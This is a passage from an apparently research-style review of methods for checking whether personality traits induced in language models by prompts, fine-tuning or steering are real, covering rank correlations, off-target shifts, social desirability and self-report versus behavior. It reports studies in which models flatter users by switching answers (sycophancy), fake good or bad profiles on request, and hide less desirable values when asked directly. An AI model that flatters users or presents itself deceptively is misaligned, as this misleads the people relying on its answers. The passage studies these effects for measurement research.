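When a trait is induced at several strengths, such as the nine levels that Serapio-García and colleagues introduced, researchers can test whether the questionnaire scores rise with the levels. They usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 if the scores rise in exactly the order of the levels, around 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is reversed.

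According to the summary by Wang and colleagues, Serapio-García and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) gave the IPIP-NEO and the BFI to 18 models under varied prompts and found the scores reliable and valid for large models trained to follow instructions. When they then tried to shape the traits, ρ between the prompted level and the score was at least 0.80 in 11 of 12 models. The prompted levels also correlated at 0.68 to 0.82 with the traits expressed in text that the models wrote, and the questionnaire scores correlated with those expressed traits at 0.67 on average. This standard is stricter than a difference between two prompts, because the inventory must first give meaningful scores in the model, the scores must rise with the prompted level, and a second kind of measurement must agree.

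Bin Tareaf required each model to pass a rank correlation check before any simulation. The model answered the IPIP-NEO-120 with every combination of traits in the experiment, and ρ had to reach 0.60. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, passed with an average of 0.93. Bin Tareaf doesn't take this as a sign of especially good induction, since the prompt describes the traits.

Another weakness showed up in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 do as well as 1, 3 and 5. The model's ρ for agreeableness was 0.96, which is practically the maximum. With three combinations at each of three levels, a model that gets the levels in perfect order scores about 0.95, or slightly more if some of its scores tie. Yet its agreeableness score rose by only 0.71 points between the lowest and the highest level, and its openness score by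 only 0.35. The same prompts moved the two scores by 3.06 and 2.22 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

Bin Tareaf therefore added a second requirement, a shift of at least one point for each trait. Two models failed to get in:

| Model | ρ, agreeableness | Shift, openness | Shift, agreeableness | Range of behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.09 | excluded for its small shift |
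| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.68 | excluded for its rank correlation |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.93 | 2.06 | admitted |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 2.22 | 3.06 | 0.94 | admitted |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 1.39 | 2.17 | 1.28 | admitted |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.95 | 2.31 | 1.84 | 0.45 | admitted |

"Range of behavior" is how much the spread of opinions in the simulated society differed between combinations of traits.

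Bin Tareaf states that the one-point rule was set after the fact. Leaving out Llama-3.2-3B also removed a model that would have seemed to contradict one of the main findings. The rule has some support, because the model with the smallest shifts also had by far the smallest range of behavior. But this pattern doesn't hold among the admitted models. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest openness shift of the four and the largest range of behavior, while Qwen2.5-32B had the largest openness shift and the smallest range. The rule may be useful for catching inductions that barely work, but it is a poor guide to how strongly a model will respond in the task.

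### Distance from the target

A researcher can also require the model's score to be close to the target. The absolute error is the distance between the two. If a prompt is meant to produce an agreeableness score of 4.0 and the model scores 4.6, the absolute error is 0.6.

Few experiments can use this standard because few have a target in scale points. Neither "very talkative" nor the "high" prompts of Feng and colleagues correspond to a particular BFI score. Bin Tareaf gives each agent a number between 0 and 1 for every trait. If 0 stands for a score of 1 and 1 for a score of 5, the lowest and highest levels in the combinations above, 0.2 and 0.8, correspond to scores of 1.8 and 4.2. A model that hit both would shift by 2.4 points. On agreeableness, Llama-3.1-8B overshot with a shift of 3.06 points and Qwen2.5-32B fell short with 1.84, but both count as passes.

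This matters little if the researcher only wants one group of agents to be more agreeable than another. It matters more for one of Bin Tareaf's simulated societies, whose traits follow the averages and spreads published for 320,128 real people. If the model exaggerates every trait, the simulated population no longer resembles the real one, even with a perfect rank correlation. Bin Tareaf recorded the absolute error during the simulations by comparing each agent's posts with its target, but considered the results too circular to report because the scoring program only looked for words associated with each trait.

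Self-reports can easily have a high rank correlation with the prompted trait levels and still contain a consistent error. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Hadfi in which models' self-reports followed the prompted levels almost perfectly (ρ between 0.93 and 0.97) but were systematically lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness than the ratings given by other models that had talked to them.

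### Off-target shifts

Inducing one trait often changes others as well. Eder and colleagues' extraversion prompt also led to higher agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower neuroticism, than their introversion prompt. They regard this as a good sign because the same traits tend to go together in people, but it makes their results harder to interpret. Participants rated the extraverted assistant as warmer, at 3.42 on average against 3.03, possibly because it was more agreeable.

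Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their anxious candidate, whose description includes the phrase "double-checks work frequently". On the BFI-10, this personality scored 5.0 on conscientiousness, as high as the conscientious one. They also collected short texts about situations at work from all six personalities, which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated from 1 to 7 without knowing which personality had written them. The ratings confirmed the intended differences, for instance on neuroticism, where the anxious personality got 5.67 and the balanced one 2.00. They also confirmed that the anxious personality was unintentionally high on conscientiousness. Wang and colleagues write that the judge rated the conscientious personality highest on this trait, but in their figures the anxious one was slightly ahead, at 6.67 to 6.50. They acknowledge that when a model without a personality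 later picked the anxious candidate for 37% of analytical tasks, it may have been choosing rigor.

How large an off-target shift is acceptable depends on the purpose of the experiment. To attribute a choice to extraversion, a researcher would ideally have the other traits stay constant. A simulation of people should instead let those traits shift with extraversion as they do in people, so a model can't fully satisfy both aims.

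Feng and colleagues treat following a trait instruction as the bare minimum and also check whether the model reproduces the relations among traits seen in people. To measure these relations, they divide the change in each other trait by the change in the intended one. For example, if a prompt raises extraversion by 2 human SDs and agreeableness by 1, the ratio is 0.5. If agreeableness among people is 0.1 SD higher for every extra SD of extraversion, the error is 0.4. They average the errors over the other five traits to get one figure for each prompt.

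All three models did worse with prompts for the high end of a trait than with prompts for the low end. The average error was 0.34 with low prompts and 0.69 with high prompts for GPT-4o-mini, 0.30 and 0.37 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.51 and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. With the high prompts, only 27% of GPT-4o-mini's off-target changes went in the same direction as in people, compared with 57% with the low prompts. So the argument that off-target changes are fine because they are human-like needs to be checked against measurements each time.

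Feng and colleagues recognize a weak point in this comparison. The human figures describe differences between people, while the model figures describe changes caused by a prompt. Extraverts may be somewhat more agreeable than introverts even if making someone more extraverted would not make them more agreeable.

Feng and colleagues write that every high prompt raised its trait in every model, but an appendix shows that the prompt for high conscientiousness failed on Llama-3.1-8B, moving its score by only 0.008 human SDs, which is indistinguishable from zero. They leave this case out of the analysis of relations because dividing by a number so close to zero would give a meaningless ratio. The model may already have been describing itself as highly conscientious. Wang and colleagues found that all six of their personalities scored at least 4.0 on this trait, which they attribute to models'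 default helpful-assistant character.

### One model, four verdicts

In this invented example, a researcher asks a model for five levels of agreeableness and wants neuroticism to stay at 3.0:

| Agreeableness asked for | Agreeableness measured | Absolute error | Neuroticism measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
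| 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The highest and lowest conditions differ by 1.2 points. If the SD over repeated runs is 0.1, *d* is 12. The scores rise in the right order, so ρ is 1. The model would also meet Bin Tareaf's one-point rule.

The average absolute error, however, is 5.8 ÷ 5 = 1.16. A model that ignored the prompt and scored 3.0 every time would have an average error of 1.2, so by this measure the induction barely improved on ignoring the prompt. The "disagreeable" version, at 3.4, is still on the agreeable side of the scale. Neuroticism also fell by 2.2 points, almost twice as much as agreeableness rose. If the model then made more generous offers in a game at the higher agreeableness levels, a researcher who had looked only at *d* and ρ would attribute the generosity to agreeableness, even though the neuroticism score changed more.

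## What can shift a model's questionnaire score besides a trait

If a prompt for extraversion raises a model's score from 3.0 to 5.0, the model passes the check. It may have gained a new disposition, but it may also have matched words in the items to words in the prompt, played a role, made itself look good, or agreed with more statements. The prompt may also have changed its answers to nearly every item, including those on extraversion. Several of these causes could contribute to the same score.

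### Shared words and shared meaning

*Lexical overlap* is shared or near-synonymous wording between the induction text and the questionnaire items. Take a prompt in the style of Serapio-García and colleagues, "I'm extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative", and compare it with the eight extraversion items of the BFI-44:

| "I see myself as someone who…" | Direction | Connection with the prompt |
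|---|---|---|
| is talkative | direct | same word |
| is full of energy | direct | same root as "energetic" |
| is outgoing, sociable | direct | near-synonym of "extraverted" |
| tends to be quiet | reversed | opposite of "talkative" |
| is reserved | reversed | opposite of "extraverted" |
| is sometimes shy, inhibited | reversed | opposite of "extraverted" |
| has an assertive personality | direct | what people expect of extraverts |
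| generates a lot of enthusiasm | direct | what people expect of extraverts |

A hypothetical model answers eight extraversion items. It gives the most extraverted answer, scored 5, to every item it can connect with the prompt and a 3 to the rest. If it could only match words, it would connect two items and score (2 × 5 + 6 × 3) ÷ 8 = 3.5. If it could also match synonyms and opposites, it would connect six and score 4.5. If it could also use some general facts about extraverts, it would connect all eight and score 5.0.

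Rewording the items therefore helps only to a limited extent. If the prompt includes "talkative", the model can still infer the answer to "Rarely lets a conversation go silent", even though the item shares no words with the prompt. Paraphrase prevents the kind of copying that Caron and Srivastava partly corrected for, but it can't remove the shared meaning, because an item unrelated in meaning to extraversion would be a poor measure of it.

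Overlap in meaning between the prompt and the questionnaire items may be more of a problem for models than for people. People who call themselves talkative also tick "is talkative", but the BFI is still useful for them because their self-descriptions draw on years of experience of themselves. A model's self-description may come entirely from a sentence the researcher has just put in its input.

A researcher can test for word matching by leaving part of the trait out of the prompt. If the prompt mentions only sociability and the scores for energy and assertiveness also rise, shared words don't fully explain the result, though general knowledge about extraverts still might. A researcher can also avoid trait words altogether. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, a study of how models simulate users, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used examples of behavior under invented trait labels.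 The persona still influenced choices that had no obvious connection with it, so this influence, at least, doesn't depend on familiar trait names.

### Answering in character

A model's questionnaire score can shift because the prompt asks it to play a role, just as a generous actor could score very low on generosity by answering as a miser. Personality prompts often ask for this kind of performance. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model had to answer "as if you are positive in openness", with similar wording for the other four traits. To respond to an item such as "I worry about things", a model only needs to predict what an anxious person would say.

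Large models are good at answering a questionnaire the way a prompt directs. *MindShift* (2025) reports tests of Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models on the MMPI, a long inventory that clinicians use to assess mental disorders. In the large models trained to follow instructions, strong prompts meant to raise scores did so in 98% to 100% of cases, and prompts meant to lower them did so in 95% to 97%. A model that knows how people with a trait answer, and does as the prompt asks, would produce the same figures, though the paper treats them as evidence that the MMPI measures the intended traits in models. The MMPI's built-in scales for inconsistent answering flagged models whose answers were erratic, but they can't rule out role-play, because a well-played role is consistent.

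A consistently played role may be all that a trait in a model amounts to. A trait is usually defined as a tendency that holds across situations, whatever produces it. If a prompted model were agreeable when bargaining, giving advice and reviewing someone's code, it would be odd to insist that it was only pretending. An actor has a life outside the theater, but the prompt stays in the model's input for the whole conversation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) takes a modest position of this sort, treating questionnaire scores as tendencies to respond in certain ways under standardized prompts, and not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions.

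This seems a reasonable way to use the word "trait", but it makes the questionnaire check less reliable. If a trait is a role played across situations, the evidence has to come from many situations. A questionnaire is only one of them, and the role is easiest to play there because each item practically names the quality being measured. The model's behavior when it isn't asked to describe itself, with the induction still in place, is more informative. If a model rates itself as generous and then keeps all the money, it has played the role only on the questionnaire.

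### Looking good and looking bad

Social desirability bias is the tendency to present oneself in a way that others will approve of. Psychologists detect it with items such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes from the Marlowe-Crowne scale. Hardly anyone is always willing to do this, so a person who claims many such virtues is probably describing themselves too favorably.

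*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this bias in models. The models tested are now obsolete, but the design is still instructive. Each model was given a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, with the number of items per prompt varied. When the number rose from one to twenty, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations, always in the flattering direction.

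GPT-4's scores may shift when it sees several items together because they make a personality test easier to recognize. Shown five random items, GPT-4 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Seeing more items might also have led the model to keep its answers consistent with one another. But when GPT-4 was given a single item and told it was taking a Big Five test, its scores moved about as far as with five items, which favors the recognition explanation.

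A hint that a personality test is coming can shift a model's answers, and a prompt full of personality adjectives may give that hint. If a researcher compares a model prompted to be agreeable with the same model without a prompt, part of the rise in its agreeableness score could come from the hint. Comparing a prompt for high agreeableness with one for low agreeableness is safer because both contain the hint.

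Okada and colleagues found that newer models can also give more socially desirable answers when told to. They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 invented people, described with adjectives for all five traits, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On a rating scale, scores for all five traits shifted significantly in the desirable direction in all nine models, by amounts comparable to the shifts in people told to fake. Each invented person's description was the same both times, so the same induction produced different profiles.

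Okada and colleagues then tried a different format, in which the model saw two statements about different traits and said which was more accurate, and by how much. An invented example is "I have a vivid imagination" against "I make people feel at ease". Both sound good, so the model can't improve its image much by choosing either. The study used 30 such pairs, and the two statements in each differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale of desirability. Only 4 of the 45 shifts were now significant. The models had been told to answer as invented people, and their scores still followed the traits assigned to those people, in most models with a correlation of at least 0.50. The scores followed the traits less closely than on the rating scale, though that scale had the advantage of collecting twice as many answers. Matched pairs are therefore a good defense against flattering answers but not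 against role-playing.

For Dark Triad inductions, the opposite distortion is the greater worry. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered about 1,000 multiple-choice items for each dark trait. Each item described an everyday situation with two answers typical of a person high in the trait and two typical of a person low in it. The score was the percentage of high-trait answers the model chose. In the baseline condition, the prompt included a promise that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

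Four other prompts gave the model a reason to look good or bad without telling it how to answer:

| | Job | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to look good | selection for a post at a psychological treatment center | a court review that could lead to less restrictive custody |
| Reason to look bad | selection for a senior post that involves decisions harmful to employees | a forensic evaluation that could lead to treatment instead of severe custody |

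When prompts gave them a reason to look good, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, especially in the job setting. All seven also scored lower on psychopathy in that setting, though some had started close to zero. When prompts gave them a reason to look bad, most scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism in the job setting, but results in the legal setting were mixed and psychopathy scores sometimes fell. Popa and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts were ambiguous. A candidate for a job that involves layoffs, for example, might well want to seem humane.

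A follow-up experiment used prompts that told the models directly to look bad. The job prompt asked for a "ruthless strategic profile", and Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The legal prompt, which asked the model to simulate severe mental deficits, had smaller but still substantial effects. GPT-4.1's results are harder to interpret because between 37.4% and 61.1% of its answers were missing or filtered out, especially in the legal setting.

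An instruction to project a ruthless strategic profile is hard to distinguish from a prompt meant to induce Machiavellianism. If the researchers had called it an induction, the 70-point rise would have counted as strong evidence that it worked. The legal prompt is more informative because it asked the model to seem impaired, not manipulative, and the dark trait scores still rose. Some of that rise may reflect a general tendency to choose bad answers.

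Flattering answers can't explain why models also score as rude, anxious or lazy when prompted to be. In those cases, the model may only be choosing answers that make it look bad. To test for this, a researcher could add items that are as undesirable as the target trait but unrelated to it. A Machiavellian model should agree that it manipulates people, but not necessarily that it forgets appointments. A model that is only choosing unflattering answers would agree with both. Less direct questions may also help. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes models that avoid claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them in response to indirect prompts.

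### Agreement, wording and format

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agree both that they are extraverted and that they are introverted. The researchers measured this as the average score on direct items minus the average score on reversed items, after reverse scoring. For someone who answers by content, the difference should be near zero, as it was on average for about a million people who took the same test online. The difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

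How much this matters depends on the inventory. If a model adds the same amount to every answer, whatever the item is about, then

change in score = amount added × (direct items − reversed items) ÷ all items

Adding 0.75 to every answer raises the direct items by 0.75 and lowers the rescored reversed items by 0.75, which produces a bias of 1.5. This doesn't change the score on a scale with equal numbers of each, but on the SD3, which has 22 direct and 5 reversed items, it raises the score by 0.75 × 17 ÷ 27 = 0.47 points.

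A constant tendency to agree cancels out when a researcher compares two conditions. The comparison can mislead if the induction changes that tendency, for example by fine-tuning the model on many examples of "strongly agree". Lulla and colleagues balanced their training answers for this reason. Researchers can also check existing data for this problem by scoring the direct and reversed items separately. After reverse scoring, the two scores should move in the same direction if the trait changed, but they will move in opposite directions if only the tendency to agree changed.

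A model's score can also depend on the questionnaire's format. Popa and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which personality scores changed substantially when the same question was worded differently or its answer options were reordered. The order of the items seems to matter less. Salecha and colleagues shuffled them in several ways and saw little effect.

Rajput and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to such changes. They trained models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labeled as high or low on each of the Big Five, which gives 32 possible profiles. To test a profile, they had the model write an essay and then answer the IPIP-NEO under three prompts, which asked for answers as numbers, phrases or letters. The variance of the answers fell in all the models for which they report it. For GPT-3.5 answering in numbers, it fell from 1.80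 to 1.23.

Lower variance means the answers are less scattered, which is useful if the scatter was noise. But a model that answered 3 to everything would have no variance at all. Rajput and colleagues calculated the variance over the 32 profiles, half of which are high on any given trait and half low. A model that expressed the profiles perfectly, with fives and ones, would have a variance of 4. The fall in variance could therefore mean that the model had become steadier, or that it was distinguishing less between profiles.

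The accuracy figures give some reason to suspect the second. No fine-tuned model got all five traits right for more than 3 of the 32 profiles, when guessing would get 1. An untuned Gemma-7B also got 3, and fine-tuning lowered its score to 2 or 1. The models did this badly even though the test prompts named the target profile. Results for single traits looked better, but a model that got each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right for only about 3 of the 32 profiles (0.62⁵, or 9%). The models tested were GPT-3.5 and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger current models may follow a profile much better. Still, a valid score requires more than steady answers under rewording.

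A more basic doubt is whether the items measure the same thing in models as in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain this with *measurement invariance*. They write the answer to an item as

answer = α + λ × trait + error

where α is the item's baseline and λ, its loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. A test is measurement invariant between two groups if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Suppose "is talkative" and "is full of energy" both depend strongly on extraversion in people, but only "is talkative" does in a model. The same total score would then mean different things. An average near the human one doesn't show that the test works, either. Human averages are often near the middle of the scale, and so is the score of a model that gives the same answer to every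 item when half of them are reversed.

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues tested for invariance and didn't find it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered the BFI-2 as 100 different personas, and the items didn't form the five clear groups, one for each trait, that they form in people. Yet when the prompt included the model's earlier answers, Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. A high alpha alone is therefore not evidence of a trait, since anything that makes answers to the items vary together will raise it. The choice of personas may have made the five groups less likely to appear, though. One persona was a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga and meditates, which gives little indication of how anxious or talkative the person is.

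Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove models lack personality. Researchers can only test whether the model of personality behind a questionnaire explains a language model's answers as well as it explains people's. Most questionnaire checks compare a model with itself, so its score doesn't have to be comparable with a human one. But researchers still need a reason to call the score "agreeableness", and validating the inventory only on people doesn't give them one.

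### Personas that change too much

Ren and colleagues asked models to simulate a user choosing between two phone cases, one vivid tangerine and one muted pewter. Changing only the user's attitude to risk could change the choice of color. A prompt about one personality trait might similarly change a model's inventory answers about other traits. In Eder and colleagues' study, GPT-5 also scored higher on openness when prompted to be extraverted than when prompted to be introverted, perhaps because the extraverted prompt led the model to simulate a generally livelier person. The rise in extraversion would then be one part of a broader change.

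Ren and colleagues don't count a model's guess about color as an error if the prompt doesn't mention color. They tested prompts that either gave the user's preference, such as muted finishes, or said the user had no consistent leaning. They then switched the user's attitude to risk and measured how much the probabilities of the two colors changed. If the model chose tangerine 80% of the time for a risk-seeking user and 50% of the time for a cautious one, the shift would be 0.30. They counted any shift above 0.15 as a failure. For a user with no leaning, the model didn't have to choose each color half the time, as long as changing the user's attitude to risk didn't shift its choices by more than 0.15.

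Ren and colleagues tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters in 477 invented decision situations. When the prompt stated a user's preference, the models failed in at most 3.6% of the situations. When it stated that the user had no preference, they failed in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. A model can pass the test with a stated preference just by picking the option the prompt names, which it can't do when the user is neutral.

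In 515 of 800 evaluations on a separate set of questions, a model reported the user's lack of preference with at least 90% accuracy while its choices still shifted with attitude to risk. This weakens the case for using questionnaires to check for off-target shifts, although the experiment used choices by simulated users, not inventory items. A researcher who wants to induce only extraversion might add that the character is average in neuroticism, obtain a neuroticism score of 3.0, and conclude that neuroticism played no part in the later choices, when the score might only show that the model could repeat the prompt.

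An irrelevant detail, such as the color of a brochure, can distort an experiment's main result. In one test, simulated users with no color preference chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund, whose brochure colors were randomly assigned. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, switching from a cautious to a risk-seeking user raised the probability of choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points, averaged over five models. With the colors swapped, the rise was 69.5 points. Three models accounted for the difference, and the other two showed almost none.

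Ren and colleagues traced much of the unwanted shift to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. When comparing the options, the models drew on the description of the user's attitude to risk, even if the question was about color. Blocking this access cut the unwanted shift by 72% to 88% but also removed nearly all of the intended effect on risky choices. A partial block reduced the average unwanted shift from 0.328 to 0.096 and left only about half of the intended effect.

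Persona prompts still seem to change what they are meant to change, since attitude to risk had almost its full effect on risky choices under the neutral prompts. It is less clear whether a later choice is due to the induced trait or to something else that came with it. The breadth of the effect also varied between models. When the choice was between equally vivid red and blue, two models hardly shifted, while two others shifted on more than four-fifths of the items. Researchers can measure this breadth by including questions that the trait shouldn't affect. If those answers shift about as much as the answers to the trait items, the prompt has changed the character in general.

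### Which explanations also apply to fine-tuning and steering

| Explanation | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | yes | only with the training texts | only with the texts behind the direction |
| Playing a role on instruction | yes | only if the test prompt describes the character | only if the test prompt describes the character |
| Looking good or bad | yes | yes | yes |
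| Response habits | yes | yes | yes |
| Broad persona effects | yes | possible | yes |

Because role-playing on instruction requires an instruction, this objection in principle applies only to traits induced by prompts. In practice, it can also apply to fine-tuning if the test prompts name the target profile, as they did in Rajput and colleagues' experiment. A pass there could have come from the prompt rather than the training. Lexical overlap with the inventory is also mainly a problem for prompts, though texts used for training or for finding a steering direction can share words with it.

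The tendency to give flattering answers probably comes partly from the training that makes chat models helpful and inoffensive, and it doesn't depend on a personality prompt. Fine-tuning on dark answers or applying a steering direction might make a model prefer whichever answer looks worst. Response habits are also part of how the model answers questions, so it is worth scoring direct and reversed items separately after any induction.

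The neutrality gap is a finding about the broad effects of prompts, but Ren and colleagues also cite steering experiments in which changing one trait still interfered with others after researchers had made the traits' directions mathematically independent. Fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses for every task, so it could easily have effects just as broad. A questionnaire that covers only the intended trait wouldn't detect them.

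## Experiments in which self-reports moved and behavior did not

If passing a questionnaire check means that a model has acquired a trait, the model should also act differently in tasks where people with that trait act differently. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* by giving personality prompts to twelve models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and several Llama and Qwen models. The prompts strongly shifted the models' self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on their choices. A result in which an induction changes self-reports but not behavior, or the reverse, is called a *dissociation*.

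The same research appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and then at ICML 2026. The ICML listing has the same abstract and no new figures for this effect. *Tracing Human-like Traits in LLMs*, an earlier workshop paper, has nearly the same abstract, so it doesn't count as a second experiment that confirms the first.

### Models without a personality prompt

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues first tested the models without inducing any traits. The models answered the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep working towards a goal. They also did five tasks, which measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and two kinds of honesty about their own confidence. Each model did each task 27 times, once for each combination of three neutral system prompts, three levels of randomness and three random seeds.

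For most pairs of a trait and a task, research on people predicts whether the behavior should increase or decrease with the trait. Conscientious people, for instance, tend to take fewer risks. The researchers counted how often a model's self-reports and behavior were related in the predicted direction, which would happen half the time by chance. The share ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait's share differed reliably from 50%. Among the models, only Qwen-235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

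This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Studies of people compare anxious people with calm ones, but this study compared runs of the same model, and self-reports varied little between runs, sometimes too little to analyze. A trait that stays constant can't predict differences in behavior, even if it causes the behavior. The researchers next changed the trait on purpose, which is a better test.

### The dilemmas and the cards

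The prompts targeted two traits, agreeableness and self-regulation, and used three methods from earlier research. The first method used prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The second gave the model a similar description in the first person and told it to respond accordingly, and the third told it to "adopt the identity" of such a character. Each method had three lists of keywords, making nine prompts per trait, which is an advantage over questionnaire checks that rely on a single wording. The prompt came directly before each task.

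One experiment tested whether the agreeableness prompts affected sycophancy. The model reads a moral dilemma and answers a question about it with only "yes" or "no". It then gets the same dilemma again, but this time the user gives the opposite answer, calls it more ethical and asks what the model thinks. The sycophancy score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's answer. The design goes back to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Asch's participants could see which answer was right, but these dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model can switch without making a factual mistake.

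The test for the self-regulation prompts was the Columbia Card Task, which measures risk-taking. The task prompt describes 32 face-down cards, gives the number and value of the good and bad ones, and tells the model to maximize its points. Good cards add points, and a bad card takes points away and ends the game. The model replies only with the number of cards it would turn over, from 0 to 32, rather than turning them over one by one. A higher number counts as more risk-taking.

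Suppose, with invented values, that one card is bad and costs 250 points, while the other 31 are worth 10 each. If *m* cards are still face down and the bad one is among them, the average value of turning over another is

[10 × (m − 1) − 250] ÷ m

This is positive when *m* is above 26, so on average the first six cards gain points, the seventh breaks even, and any later card loses points. A model that names 3 is too cautious, and one that names 15 is too bold.

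### A large shift in self-report and a small one in behavior

The usual way to analyze such an experiment is to ask how much the prompt changed the score. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues worked in the other direction and asked how well the score reveals whether the model had a personality prompt. They used logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log odds of a personality prompt = constant + β × score + controls

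The analysis controlled for the model, the level of randomness and the variation of the prompt. Scores are in standard deviations (SDs), so a score one SD higher multiplies the odds by *e*^β. A β of 0 means that the score doesn't help predict the outcome. The ranges below cover the three prompting methods, and the last column is calculated from the coefficients.

| Induced trait | Score | β | Odds multiplied by |
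|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeableness | sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulation | self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulation | cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

If the odds that a run had an agreeableness prompt start at even, and everything else in the regression is equal, a self-reported agreeableness score one SD higher raises those odds to at least 37 to 1. A sycophancy score one SD higher raises them to 1.4 to 1 at most.

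The self-report coefficients were all significant and the risk-taking coefficients were not. For sycophancy, the results ranged from not significant to p < 0.001, so at least one prompting method had a detectable effect. The abstract's phrase "little or inconsistent effect" is therefore more accurate than "no effect". A small β is roughly comparable to Cohen's *d*, and psychologists would call a *d* of 0.32 small.

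The self-regulation prompts also changed self-reports of other traits. Conscientiousness had a coefficient of 4.2 to 4.8, higher than that of self-regulation. This is probably because the keywords "disciplined", "organized" and "persistent" describe a conscientious person at least as well as a self-regulated one, and the BFI asks about being disorganized and persevering with tasks. The prompts lowered self-reported agreeableness (coefficients of −1.1 to −1.8) and openness (−2.2 to −2.8). The agreeableness prompts had no consistent effect on self-reported self-regulation (−0.44 to 0.50).

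Han, Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the self-regulation prompts lowered agreeableness and openness, but the scores may not have fallen. All six traits were in the regression together, so each coefficient compares runs that are equal on the other five. Suppose the prompt raised conscientiousness by 1.5 points and agreeableness by 0.3. If unprompted runs with 1.5 points more conscientiousness usually have 0.8 more agreeableness, agreeableness rose less than expected and could get a negative coefficient. For the same reason, the larger coefficient for conscientiousness means that it distinguished the prompted runs better, but it may not have risen by more points. The raw change in each score would show whether agreeableness and openness fell and whether conscientiousness rose the most.

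### How much the missing effect proves

A non-significant coefficient doesn't show that the prompt left behavior unchanged. For example, an estimate of 0.20 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.45 is compatible with both no effect and a moderate one. To argue that an effect is absent, a researcher has to decide how large an effect would matter, say 0.2, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Results are also easier to judge in the task's own units, such as "the prompt made models turn over half a card fewer", than as odds ratios.

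The regression also estimates a single effect of the prompt for all twelve models, though it allows some models to be more sycophantic than others overall. In the earlier analysis without personality prompts, higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy in the small models (a coefficient of −10.46) and more in the large ones (6.61). Both coefficients were significant, but the coefficient for all the models together (0.91) was not. If the agreeableness prompts also had opposite effects in different models, the pooled result would not show it.

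Some models may hardly respond to persona prompts because of how their developers trained them. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two models with different strengths of alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. Persona prompts such as "be creative" or "be thorough" had no effect on sycophancy in Claude Sonnet, the more strongly aligned model. These prompts weren't meant to induce agreeableness, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason to want separate results for each model.

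A more serious problem is that the two tasks may not measure the induced traits. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues cite research that links agreeableness in people to going along with others to keep harmony. But their prompts also describe the character as "compassionate" and "empathetic". A compassionate person who thinks an action would hurt someone may be harder to talk out of that view, and the question is explicitly about what is more ethical. An agreeable model could therefore reasonably become more sycophantic on some dilemmas and less on others.

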